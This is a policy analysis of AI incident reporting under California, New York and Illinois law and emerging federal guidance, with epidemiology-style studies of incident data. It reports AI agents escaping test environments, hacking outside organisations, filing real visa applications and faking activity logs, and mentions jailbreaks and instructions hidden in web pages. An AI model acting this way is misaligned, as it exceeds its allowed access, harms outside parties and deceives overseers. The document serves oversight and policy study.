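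The office must publish its first annual summary on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's official listing, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The summary, which will go to the legislature and the governor, must combine and anonymise the incidents the office has reviewed and leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Because the law covers so few developers and defines incidents so narrowly, the summary may describe only a handful of incidents, or none.

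An empty summary would not show that developers had no incidents to report. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said there that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

### Sending reports to the federal government

SB 53 allows California to share incident reports with the federal government but does not require it to. The Office of Emergency Services or the attorney general "may transmit" a report to federal officials, the governor, the legislature or another state agency. They must first "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity or national security. No report is publicly known to have been sent to a federal agency, but because the reports are confidential, one could have been.

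Illinois's wording is almost identical. New York's is more favourable to sharing. It lets the office send reports to other government bodies at its discretion and gives examples of what to consider, including how severe the incident was, whether the risk is continuing and whether agencies need to coordinate. The office may also consider trade secrets and security, but does not have to.

New York can also send the federal government developers' summaries of internal risk assessments. The clauses that let California and Illinois send it incident reports do not mention these summaries. Arnold and Llerena find such restrictions confusing, since information about unreleased models is among the most likely to matter for national security, where the federal government would usually take the lead.

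States notify the CDC of disease cases voluntarily, so a voluntary power to share AI incident reports can still work. But a California epidemiologist with a measles case knows which CDC office to contact, how quickly and what to include, and can expect help in return. SB 53 specifies none of this for an AI incident, and it directs officials to consider carefully the risks of sending a report but not the risks of withholding it. A data use agreement could settle how a federal agency would protect a developer's secrets, so that officials would not have to work this out during an emergency.

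For the most urgent incidents, a report might reach a federal agency without passing through the state. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three laws require the developer to tell "an authority" that is appropriate to the incident, including any law enforcement or public safety agency with jurisdiction. The FBI seems to qualify. But the developer has to choose whom to tell, and the laws don't require the chosen agency to inform the others, so a federal agency and a state office could each have incomplete information.

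### Complying through a federal standard

SB 53 also offers developers a way to satisfy California by following a federal standard. It works in three steps.

1. The Office of Emergency Services adopts a regulation designating a federal law, regulation or guidance document. The federal document must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk, and its standards for incident reporting must be at least "substantially equivalent" to California's.
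2. A developer tells the office that it intends to comply by meeting the federal standard.
3. California then treats the developer as complying with the state's reporting rules for as long as it meets the federal ones. If it fails to meet them, it violates California law.

The third step could make voluntary federal reporting guidance legally enforceable. If California designated a federal standard and a developer chose to follow it, the state's attorney general could seek penalties when the developer failed to report. This would cover only developers that opted in, and would work only if the federal guidance was strict enough for California to accept.

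Under this arrangement California might receive fewer reports, because the federal standard doesn't have to require reporting to the state. New York avoids that problem by requiring developers to send its office a copy of any federal report at the same time. Reports would go from company to federal agency to state, the reverse of the route for disease, but both governments would have the same information, and no state official would have to decide whether to share it.

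In Illinois, the agency "shall" designate federal standards that qualify, so it has less discretion than the agencies in the other two states. But the conditions are stricter. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the federal requirements must match the state's on independent audits as well as incident reporting. The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, so Illinois may have nothing to designate for some time.

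### Should developers have to report more?

The breach has led even OpenAI to call for a stronger law. In August the company said that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier and stricter bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. OpenAI's leaders opposed that bill, and Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

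GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, recommends requiring developers to report near misses as well as incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. Under its other proposals, developers would have to preserve specified data and make it easier to trace an agent's actions to its source. Independent investigators would examine sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. Developers would then have to plan how to fix what went wrong, and someone would check that they had done it and share the lessons with other companies.

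The European case supports GovAI's emphasis on investigation. EU authorities heard about the breach, but their rules do not require an independent investigation or routine sharing of lessons across the industry. The most detailed public findings came from researchers whom OpenAI invited in, and it set the limits of their work. Under a wider duty to report, California would have learned that the breach happened, but not necessarily why.

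*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment whose lead writer is Scott Singer, focuses on making SB 53 work. The law trusts companies to manage risks and disclose their evidence, while government bodies check their claims. The report argues that for this to succeed, California must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, decide how to triage it, and strengthen the organisations that can evaluate AI systems. Michael Chen, one of the report's writers, has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, so the state is acquiring some of the expertise it needs.

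There is also a reasonable case for keeping the duty narrow. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the state did not mean the law to cover "every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company". An office with few AI specialists could miss a dangerous incident among hundreds of minor ones. Companies might also search less thoroughly for problems if every discovery led to a report that a regulator or plaintiff could use against them. The American Enterprise Institute favours mandatory transparency as a starting point because prescriptive rules cannot keep up with changes in AI, and a detailed list of reportable events could soon be out of date.

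The volume of reports is a weaker objection than it first appears. California's government refers to "dozens" of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. Near misses would add to that number, perhaps greatly, but the CDC handles millions of case reports a year, partly by asking for faster notification of the most urgent diseases. Arnold and Llerena suggest a similar approach for AI, in which a developer could send a brief notice while still dealing with an incident and a fuller report later, and less urgent events could go into periodic reports. They would save narrow definitions for more burdensome duties, since a report of a few sentences does not need such a high threshold.

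The concern about candour is harder to answer. GovAI proposes testing "safe harbor" arrangements, which would give some legal protection to companies that report early and frankly. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies anonymise and combine some reports. Those reports could help officials follow trends, but not contain a particular model. Safe harbour would also be difficult for one state to offer alone, because a company could still fear investigation by another state or by whichever federal agency received its report.

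### California's plans

On 18 September, Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new AI safety rules, reviving the idea of a "kill switch" from the bill he had vetoed two years earlier (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The resulting recommendations came out on 18 November, and the state's Government Operations Agency prepared them with advice from four outside experts and the Office of Emergency Services.

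*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes proposals that would expand incident reporting. The state would also set minimum safety standards for AI companies and require independent testing throughout a model's development and use. Companies would need a verified plan for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It could also limit the use of AI systems to design their successors.

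These are proposals, and developers' duty to report incidents remains as narrow as it was in July. Newsom has signed two related laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, but they cover organisations that verify and audit AI systems, not incident reports. Wider reporting will probably need another vote in the legislature, where opponents secured the narrow definition in 2025. If California changes its definition, the three states will collect reports on different sets of incidents unless New York and Illinois follow.

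The power to order a shutdown could matter as much as wider reporting. It would let California respond to an incident itself, as a health department does, instead of depending on a federal agency. The state would still need federal help with an attack from abroad or a model that had spread to computers in other states, and political hostility could make that help harder to arrange. When he announced the recommendations, Newsom accused the federal government of a "reckless failure" to oversee AI. State officials who share his view may be reluctant to trust federal agencies with a developer's secrets.

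## A test of public health methods on AI incident data

If states pass on their AI incident reports, federal officials will want to know whether incidents are becoming more common. Epidemiologists often have to answer the same question about diseases using incomplete records, and in 2026 two research teams published attempts to apply epidemiological methods to AI incidents. Reports to California are confidential, so both teams relied mainly on public sources, especially news reports. Three people worked on both papers, including Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database.

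The database collects news stories and other public accounts of harm or near harm involving AI. It recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). A monitor at the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, gathers news automatically and counted 435 incidents in January 2026. Neither series shows whether AI is becoming more dangerous.

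### What a count of incidents mixes together

The number of reports depends on how widely people use a system, how often its use causes harm, and how likely somebody is to report the harm. The figures in this example are invented.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Uses of the system | 100 million | 200 million |
| Harmful events per million uses | 10 | 8 |
| Harmful events | 1,000 | 1,600 |
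| Share that somebody reports | 5% | 6.25% |
| Reports | 50 | 100 |

Reports double even though the rate of harm falls by 20 percent. Total harm still rises by 60 percent because use grows, so officials would have reason to worry about that growth. They could not tell this from the last row alone.

Something similar has happened with self-driving cars. Mengesha and colleagues found 537 crash reports in federal road safety data for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025. But they estimate that the cars' mileage grew from about 57 million to 187 million, so the rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 reports per million miles. The mileage is uncertain because they extrapolated it from industry figures, and one crash can produce several reports. Even so, the mileage estimate would have to be badly wrong for the rate to have risen.

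Nobody knows what share of AI harms reaches a public database. Someone has to notice the harm, recognise that AI played a part and make it public, and then the database has to include it. A chatbot's shocking reply to an American user may reach a database within a day, but the harm done by a credit-scoring model that quietly penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English may never be recorded. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, also warns that such databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies.

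The share also changes over time. Booth (2026) reports in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* that Daniel Atherton, an editor at the AI Incident Database, attributes part of the recent rise to closer media scrutiny. Atherton and McGregor (2026) explain in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* that the database records allegations without ruling on every claim. Its entries are therefore closer to the "possible" cases of the vaping outbreak than to confirmed ones.

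### Six phases of an AI harm

Abraham and colleagues took their approach from health agencies' work during the COVID-19 pandemic. Case counts were often too unreliable for precise estimates, but governments still had to act, so the agencies described the epidemic in broad phases such as acceleration, peak and decline. The researchers defined six phases for a type of AI harm, each with its own suggested responses. The last column of the table shows how their rules classified 128 months of self-driving car incidents from the database.

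| Phase | Meaning | Share of months |
|---|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | No known incidents, perhaps because nobody has detected any | 57% |
| Rare occurrence | Occasional incidents without sustained growth | 0% |
| Rapid expansion, unmitigated | Incidents grow faster than use | 13% |
| Endemic, unmitigated | The rate is high and steady | 10% |
| Endemic, mitigated | Incidents continue, but at a lower rate and with less severe harm | 20% |
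| Rare, mitigated | Incidents are few and minor, and controls are working | 0% |

In principle, an analyst first uses nowcasting, a technique from epidemiology, to estimate how many recent incidents have yet to appear in the records. The analyst then divides the adjusted counts by a measure of use and corrects for surges in media attention. Simple rules assign each month to a phase according to the level and recent trend of the resulting counts.

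The data on self-driving cars were too sparse for much of this analysis. The database had only 75 incidents in more than ten years, and the researchers had mileage for only four of those years, so the phases largely describe changes in the number of incidents drawn from news reports. The phases also depend on the thresholds the researchers chose. Moving one threshold slightly shifts 26 months, a fifth of the total, between the two endemic phases.

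### The test against California's collision records

Self-driving cars offer a rare chance to check the method. California requires companies that test them on public roads to report collisions within ten days and mileage every year, with penalties for those that don't. These records don't depend on news coverage. Abraham and colleagues classified each of 85 months twice, once from the database and once from the state's records, and compared the results.

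The two classifications agreed in 13 months, or 15.3 percent. Luck alone would have produced agreement in about 9.7 percent, given how often each source yielded each phase. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, takes the agreement beyond luck and divides it by the most that was possible:

κ = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The kappa was 0.062, so an analyst could learn almost nothing about the phase in the mandatory records from the phase inferred from the news.

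Delays in news coverage do not explain the result. The correlation between the two monthly counts was only 0.12. Allowing for a two-month delay raised it to 0.20, which was still not statistically significant.

The suspension of Cruise, a robotaxi company, shows how badly news-based data can mislead. After Cruise stopped operating in October 2023, its collisions in the state's records fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. But measured risk in the database rose slightly because the suspension attracted so much news coverage. An official who relied on the database could have concluded that the problem was getting worse when the collisions had nearly stopped.

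The kappa figure probably makes news data look weaker than it is. The database had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, while the state recorded at least one collision every month, so the two sources could not agree in more than half of the months. They agreed in a third of the other 39. The database also includes incidents outside California, which the state's records would not contain. The paper dates the comparison from January 2019 to February 2025, which is 74 months, not 85. These problems make the exact figure unreliable, but they do not explain why the database missed the effect of the Cruise suspension.

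### What expert reading recovered

Abraham and colleagues conclude that a panel of experts should decide the phase, using the statistics as one input. They do not describe convening a panel, but they read the database's reports themselves to show how one might reason.

They set aside incidents involving Tesla cars, which had human supervisors, and focused on California. They also assumed that companies rarely make their cars more dangerous, so the number of incidents would mostly depend on the miles driven. Three events then stood out: Waymo's first reported incident in February 2016, Cruise's arrival on the roads by June 2022, and its withdrawal in October 2023.

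The researchers link the two Cruise dates to the riskiest period in the mandatory records. The match is loose because the nearest shifts they detected statistically in those records came in December 2021 and August 2023. The readers also knew the industry's history and had access to the state's data, though they tried not to use it. In a fairer test, experts who had not seen the state's data would read the news reports.

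The researchers acknowledge that their reading identified changes in the number of cars on the road, not in how dangerous each car was. Their assumption about safety largely ruled out changes in the danger of each car, so a regulator would want to test that assumption.

Still, using experts in this way is consistent with how disease surveillance works. In the vaping outbreak, state investigators read medical records and spoke to doctors before classifying a case. In a conference summary of their paper, Abraham and colleagues describe their contribution as "structuring expert judgment, not replacing it". In *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, a presentation to a NIST workshop in May, McGregor (2026) concluded that nowcasting AI incidents was possible but "super hard".

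### Deepfakes

Abraham and colleagues could not check their deepfake results against a mandatory record because none exists. They analysed 296 incidents and used the popularity of eight deepfake programs on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, as a rough measure of use. The risk, adjusted for this measure and for media attention, rose in March 2022 and stayed above its long-run average for 43 months, though the raw count did not surge until 2023.

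The researchers call this a lasting change, but the details depend on how they divide the data. With a finer division, the main jump comes in January 2023, and risk is close to average again from February 2025, when the raw count was at its highest. Deepfakes may have become less risky relative to the number of people using the tools, or the popularity measure may have grown faster than actual use. Better data on use would be needed to tell which.

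The two cases also differ in who could respond. Uber suspended its self-driving tests within nine days of a fatal crash in 2018, but nobody can recall deepfake software that thousands of people have copied. A developer could likewise suspend a frontier model that runs only on its own computers. If thieves published the model online, nobody could recall it either, and even an accurate warning might come too late to contain it.

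### Comparing two periods

Mengesha and colleagues use a simpler method, which compares one period with the next. An analyst begins with the equivalent of an epidemiologist's case definition, specifying who or what is at risk, what exposes them to it, which harmful events to count and over what period. The analyst then estimates exposure and harm separately for both periods and places the result in one of four categories:

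- **Escalating:** the rate of harm is rising, and exposure is steady or growing.
- **Mitigating:** exposure is growing, but the rate of harm is not.
- **Concentrating:** exposure is shrinking, but the rate of harm is not.
- **Receding:** the rate of harm is falling, and exposure is steady or shrinking.

Comparing periods removes any bias that stays constant. If news outlets always reported 5 percent of incidents, a doubling of reports would still mean that harm had doubled. The method would give the wrong result in the invented example above, where the share of events reported increased.

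The main case study covers conversations in which Americans seek support from a chatbot about suicide or self-harm. The AI Incident Database contained two matching incidents in 2024 and 12 in 2025, but these counts are a poor measure of how often such conversations occur because most are private. The researchers instead combined usage estimates with OpenAI's published figures on ChatGPT. They estimated that such conversations increased from about 4 million to 12 million, and that those in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it increased from 2.4 million to 4 million. The rate of harmful responses therefore fell from about 60 percent to 33 percent.

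This would make the trend "mitigating", but their model gave that category a probability of only 58.6 percent, and a probability of 31.6 percent that the trend was unclassifiable. The estimates also assume that other companies' chatbots behaved like ChatGPT, and they depend on figures from a company with an interest in the answer.

The method worked less well for deliberate misuse. The researchers could not classify the trend in AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial companies or in deepfake scams, because attackers do not disclose how often they try and failed attacks often go unreported. A state or federal office would face the same difficulty in tracking criminals' use of frontier models.

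### Why frontier incidents need investigation more than counting

Both papers strengthen the case for mandatory reporting, although the direct comparison covers only one industry in one state. Mandatory records also have gaps, as the measles data show, but those gaps depend less on what interests journalists. Companies are unlikely to fill such gaps voluntarily. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) writes that in eight years companies have not shared incident data the way the database's founders hoped, partly because a written record of harm could help someone sue them.

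Calculating the rate of AI incidents requires data on how much AI systems are used, as well as incident reports. SB 53 does not require an incident report to include any measure of use, so even complete reporting would not show whether the rate was rising or falling.

But these methods suit frequent, similar harms, and the incidents that frontier AI laws cover are few and varied. Analysts following Mengesha and colleagues' procedure for incident databases don't estimate a trend if either period has fewer than three matching incidents. California's reports could easily fall below that number. Even with a few more, chance could create an apparent trend. If four similar incidents occurred over two years at a constant underlying rate, there would be a 31 percent chance that at least three fell in the second year.

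Investigators can still learn a lot from a single incident. Sidhu and colleagues distinguish between analysing many incidents for trends and reconstructing what happened in one. Reconstructing an incident involving an AI agent requires logs of the agent's actions and information about its training, instructions and available tools. Outside investigators examined the Hugging Face breach and learned that OpenAI's agents had faked activity logs, which no count of incidents could have shown. The vaping outbreak was also discovered through a handful of patients in Wisconsin, before there was a national count to analyse.

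Aviation extends this approach to near misses. International rules require investigators to examine them without assigning blame, according to *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026). Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for tracking near misses in AI.

Counting may also become useful for frontier AI when it includes near misses, because they are more common than disasters. California's government already refers to dozens of recent cases in which models escaped their test environments. If developers had to report every escape and the number of tests they had run, officials could calculate a rate, much as researchers can for self-driving cars, and investigate when it rose.

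## Federal handling of AI incident reports since October 2026

Federal officials began demanding AI incident reports in October 2026, after Anthropic told them its model had filed 20 incomplete visa applications. According to Hoefer, the model filed them in May and August, using the real State Department website when its practice form failed to load. The department processed none of the applications and said its systems were never compromised.

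Anthropic reported the episode without a clear legal duty to do so. In *AI Goes Off Script*, Fischer and Presta (2026) find that no federal law clearly requires companies to report such events, and that no escape by an AI agent so far clearly meets the states' definition of a critical safety incident.

Other companies have been slower. OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached the country's Medicare statistics portal, then emailed a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. These companies decided for themselves when to report and whom to tell.

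### The task force's demand

By 13 October the White House's Super Intelligence Force was telling AI companies to report any rogue behaviour by their products and fix it immediately. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) called this a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over the companies. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the task force's leaders warned they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility".

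The task force has little power of its own to back up that warning. When President Trump named its leaders in early October, it had no statutory authority, budget or formal place in government, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). It answers to the president and his chief of staff. The companies' main promise to the government is a one-page accord that six of them signed in September. Trump has called it "morally binding", but it sets no penalties or timetable. Microsoft and Amazon attended the signing but declined to sign.

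The task force's leaders do have powers in their other jobs. Jay Clayton, the chairman, is the Director of National Intelligence, and Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. Before he joined the task force, Ferguson had opened an FTC investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and the research group METR over agents that escaped their test environments. This makes the warning more credible, but it also gives companies a reason to say less, because a frank report to the task force could reach the head of an agency that is investigating them.

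At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the task force put Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, in charge of designing a process for AI companies to report incidents. The process is meant to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (in which a user tricks a model into ignoring its safeguards) and other problems. The meeting also started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle AI. According to a White House account, nobody at the meeting discussed new laws or rules. In mid-November, Michael was still working on the process with companies.

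### The key practices

On 16 October, the day after the meeting, NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents. The document uses "super intelligence" or "SI" throughout because an executive order of 29 September told agencies to stop using the term "artificial intelligence".

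The guidance came after OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all disclosed that summer that their models had escaped from tests and hacked real organisations. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that many of the companies' researchers think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have occurred.

The agencies' main contribution to reporting is a definition. An event is a control incident if it meets three conditions:

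- An AI agent takes significant actions.
- Neither its operator nor an adversary instructed it to take them.
- The actions compromise limits that the operator set, explicitly or implicitly, to define the task or keep humans in charge.

The actions do not have to affect anyone outside the company. The visa applications appear to qualify. Anthropic may never have expressly told the model to stay off the real website, but it implied this by giving the model a practice form.

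The second condition excludes some events that could look the same from outside. The guidance counts an agent as instructed if it follows instructions that an attacker hid in a web page, or if someone secretly built it to misbehave.

A control near miss is an event that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one. State law covers hardly any such events.

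The federal definitions are less precise than a disease case definition. The guidance has no separate classes for confirmed and probable incidents, and it leaves "significant" undefined. Under the guidance, each organisation should set its own criteria and severity scores, with common severity scores listed as future work. Until common scores exist, two companies could both follow the guidance and report very different numbers of incidents.

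The agencies have not described the category consistently. In a press release four days later, NSA (2026) referred to actions "with real-world impacts that are outside of the user's intent". A company that relied on the press release might leave out an escape that its staff contained before it affected anyone, although the guidance would include it.

#### Who should hear about an incident

Three of the ten practices concern reporting. Companies should coordinate with the parties an incident affects, notify the government and share information publicly. They should also prepare a channel for outsiders to report incidents to them, which would have been useful to the Philadelphia police. The "Notify Government" practice is the guidance's closest equivalent to case notification, although the information would come from a company instead of a state.

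According to Hoefer, the guidance provides channels for telling NIST, the NSA and CISA about incidents and near misses. It also asks companies to preserve evidence, keep logs that are hard to tamper with, reconstruct what the agents did and write a report afterwards. A company that did all this could give federal investigators far more than the short description California requires. But the practices are voluntary, so a company could notify the agencies late, or not at all, without breaking any rule.

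Deadlines that vary with urgency, like the CDC's, would need the common severity scores that the agencies have yet to write.

The three agencies also need to agree on who does what when a report arrives. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), published on 2 November, covers a May workshop of more than 400 people from government, industry and academia. Its areas for future work include sharing information and clarifying the responsibilities of those who develop, deploy and use AI systems.

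### The November advice on liability

In mid-November the task force tried a different approach to getting companies to report, advising federal agencies to limit companies' regulatory liability for the next 12 months, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. Officials reportedly told a closed meeting that the agencies' existing standards for taking action might be outdated and might discourage companies from sharing information. The limits could last longer than a year.

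This account needs some caution because Emergent sells software for building apps and its article relies on an unnamed administration official. The article dates the announcement to Saturday 14 November but also refers to a Thursday meeting, which would have been on the 12th. It does not quote any written advice, and the exact terms matter. If an agency only paused enforcement for 12 months, a company that reported an incident in the third month could still face action over it in the thirteenth. A promise never to use the report against the company would protect it much more.

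Even a generous federal promise would leave other risks. The task force cannot stop private lawsuits or prevent a state attorney general from using a report. California's attorney general has already subpoenaed OpenAI. Foreign regulators may also act on what they learn. Fischer and Presta report that when OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach to the European Union's AI Office, the office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation.

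It is also unclear how much liability companies face. Fischer and Presta argue that companies mostly bear no responsibility when their AI agents hack someone. The main federal computer crime law requires proof that an attacker intentionally gained unauthorised access, which is hard to show when an AI system acted by itself. If they are right, fear of prosecution explains only part of the companies' reluctance. Embarrassment, lost customers and the prospect of new regulation may matter more, and no federal agency can protect companies from those.

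Federal officials may hear about incidents that no law requires anyone to disclose if they can convince AI companies that reporting will not lead to punishment.

By early December the task force had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Auditors could find incidents that a company had missed or chosen not to report, but that would help federal agencies only if the auditors could tell them what they found.

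### What federal cyber rules would cover

A separate federal reporting system could soon cover some AI incidents. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) will require organisations in sectors such as energy and healthcare to report serious cyber incidents to CISA. They will have 72 hours to report an incident once they reasonably believe it has occurred, and 24 hours to report a ransom payment.

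The rule implementing this duty was not yet in force on 10 November. CISA proposed it in April 2024, missed the legal deadline of October 2025 for finishing it, and sent a final version to the White House for review on 1 October 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, found that it was still under review. The government has not released the final text, so it is uncertain which organisations and incidents the rule will cover. *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, a notice from the law firm Wiley, lists coverage of both among the issues that companies might raise with officials during the review.

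For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA. An older law requires these reports and defines an incident broadly. The definition, quoted in CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines*, includes violations of "security policies, security procedures, or acceptable use policies" as well as threats to data and computer systems. The State Department might therefore have had to tell CISA about the visa applications if it had recognised them as the work of a runaway model, even though the model did not break into anything.

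These laws place the duty on the organisation whose systems are attacked. According to guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA, an AI system is the source of a control incident, while a computer system or information is the target of a cybersecurity incident. One event can be both, but the two organisations involved know different things about it. The table applies this distinction to several cases. Its entries are inferences from the definitions, since no agency has published a ruling on these cases.

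| Event | Control incident? | Who might have to tell CISA |
|---|---|---|
| A model files visa applications | Probably | The State Department, under existing law |
| A model sends police a false tip | Probably | Nobody |
| OpenAI's agents breach Hugging Face | Yes | Hugging Face, if the new rule covers it |
| Gemini hacks three companies | Probably | Any of the three that the new rule covers |
| A criminal uses an AI tool to attack a hospital | No, because someone instructed the tool | The hospital, if the new rule covers it |
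| An agent escapes a test but reaches no outside system | Yes, if its actions were significant | Nobody |

The last column does not include the developer. CIRCIA might require an AI company to report an attack on its own systems, if the final rule covers the company, but that duty does not fit an attack its model carries out on someone else. CISA could therefore learn of a breach at an organisation without learning which model was responsible or whether it was still running.

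CISA's voluntary form has a similar bias. On the version released on 9 November, respondents indicate whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or an insider threat, and use a standard vocabulary to describe an adversary's behaviour. Hugging Face could have described the attack in those terms, but OpenAI would have found it harder to use them to explain why its own agents began one.

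Recent federal warnings have also focused on human attackers. On 30 November CISA issued an alert about "agentic offensive frameworks", tools that let attackers use AI agents to hit more targets faster. The next day the FBI's director promoted a six-step plan whose aims include streamlining intrusion reporting. *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026) describes both. Neither the alert nor the plan concerns agents that act without instructions, but a victim may not be able to tell which kind of attack it faces. Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had broken in, but the public did not learn whose agent it was until several days later. Federal officials may have to match a victim's report to CISA or the FBI with a developer's report to NIST to realise that both describe the same event.

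### Where the states fit in

Officials have not mentioned states in their public descriptions of the federal process. According to Stan, the task force's job is to coordinate the government's dealings with consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. Michael has been assigned to build a channel from companies to federal officials. The November NIST bulletin mentions the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users but not those of state offices.

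The White House is building a system for companies to send AI incident reports directly to the federal government, although California has required reports since January. Disease surveillance developed in nearly the opposite way. States were already collecting reports when federal officials asked for copies, and the CDC built its system around state reporting.

Reporting directly to federal agencies has advantages. There are only a few frontier developers, the agencies already deal with them, and sending a report to California or New York first could delay it by hours. If companies promptly reported everything to the federal government, states would have little to add on most incidents.

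Federal reporting is voluntary, while the states can punish a large developer that fails to report. California can also receive reports from the public and from companies' employees. GovAI notes that the public has learned of recent incidents only through independent research and disclosures by AI companies, victims and government evaluators. A federal office that received reports only from developers would therefore miss some of what a state might learn.

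Leaving the states out could also harm the response. A state office might question a company about an incident that federal agencies were already investigating, or assume that those agencies were investigating an incident they knew nothing about. The states' laws let them send reports to federal agencies, but no federal agency has publicly told them where to send one.

### Federal powers over AI and over disease

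The CDC has limited power over states, and for AI incidents federal agencies have even less to offer or demand. The gap is much wider for some powers than for others.

| Power | Disease | Frontier AI | What the executive branch could do without a new statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receive reports | CDC runs a national system for 60 jurisdictions | NIST, the NSA and CISA take voluntary reports | Name one office and accept reports from states |
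| Protect reports | A statute lets CDC promise confidentiality for certain data | Existing law protects some cyber information | Sign agreements and limit its own use of reports |
| Fund states | CDC makes regular grants | The task force has no budget | Offer services or staff time instead of money |
| Send help | CDC sends specialists, usually by invitation | Agencies have relevant staff but no established arrangement with states | Agree to help a state that asks |
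| Compel action | CDC can quarantine travellers but has no general power to demand data | Agencies can investigate under existing laws | Use contracts, investigations and perhaps emergency economic powers |

Receiving reports is the easiest of these to arrange. The executive branch could open an AI reporting desk without waiting for Congress, as quickly as the CDC set up its polio unit in 1955. But a future president could close the desk just as quickly, so states would have reason to hesitate before building their own procedures around it.

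Protecting reports is harder because one agency's promise may not bind another. CISA can protect some voluntary reports from disclosure under its Protected Critical Infrastructure Information Program. The program seems well suited to an account of how an attacker entered a power company's network, but less suited to an account of how a model deceived its developer. Federal agencies could promise in a data use agreement not to pass a state's reports to regulators, but they would still have to obey court orders. Only Congress could protect all AI incident reports in a way that overrides other laws.

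The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives companies legal protection when they share technical information about cyber threats. It was due to expire in December 2026, and three dozen business groups were asking Congress to renew it for ten years, according to Geller (2026), in *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*. The act would not cover every kind of control incident, but companies will be warier of sharing anything with the government if Congress lets it expire.

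State AI offices receive no grants like the CDC's, and the task force has none to give. Congress would have to fund any such grants. Federal agencies could instead offer help such as training or access to their testers, which could begin under existing budgets. A state office with few AI specialists might value that help more than a small grant.

Existing federal capabilities may come closest to the CDC's in helping states, since CAISSI could examine a model that a state office cannot study. But a California official with a worrying report does not know which agency would respond, how soon, or whether it would share its findings.

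Compelling companies to report is the power that most clearly calls for a statute, although the executive branch has some options. In 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that gives presidents powers over industry, to require developers of the largest models to report their safety tests. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. A new order on incidents would face legal challenges and could be just as short-lived.

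The government could also write reporting duties into its contracts with AI companies. But a large AI company with hundreds of millions of other users could give up a federal contract more easily than a hospital could give up Medicare.

Informal pressure may be more effective for now. According to Hashim and colleagues, the administration in effect already approves advanced models before their release, even though no statute requires it. A company waiting for approval has good reason to stay on friendly terms with federal officials and to report incidents when asked. But this pressure works only on companies that want something from the government, officials can apply it unevenly, and it doesn't bring in reports from the states.

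### The federal challenge to state AI laws

The CDC relies on state laws that require doctors to report disease, but the Trump administration has tried to limit state AI laws. In an executive order of 11 December 2025, the president told the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge such laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify those it considered too burdensome. He also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.

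An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself. The administration would need a court ruling that strikes the law down, an act of Congress, or a federal rule based on powers Congress has already granted. The state reporting laws still stood at the end of November 2026, when Fischer and Presta described state rules as the main source of American reporting requirements.

The threat could discourage cooperation even if no state loses in court. State lawyers may not want to give incident reports to a federal government that might use them as evidence that the state's law is burdensome or unnecessary. The CDC has had disputes with states over data, but it has never tried to abolish the state laws that require reporting.

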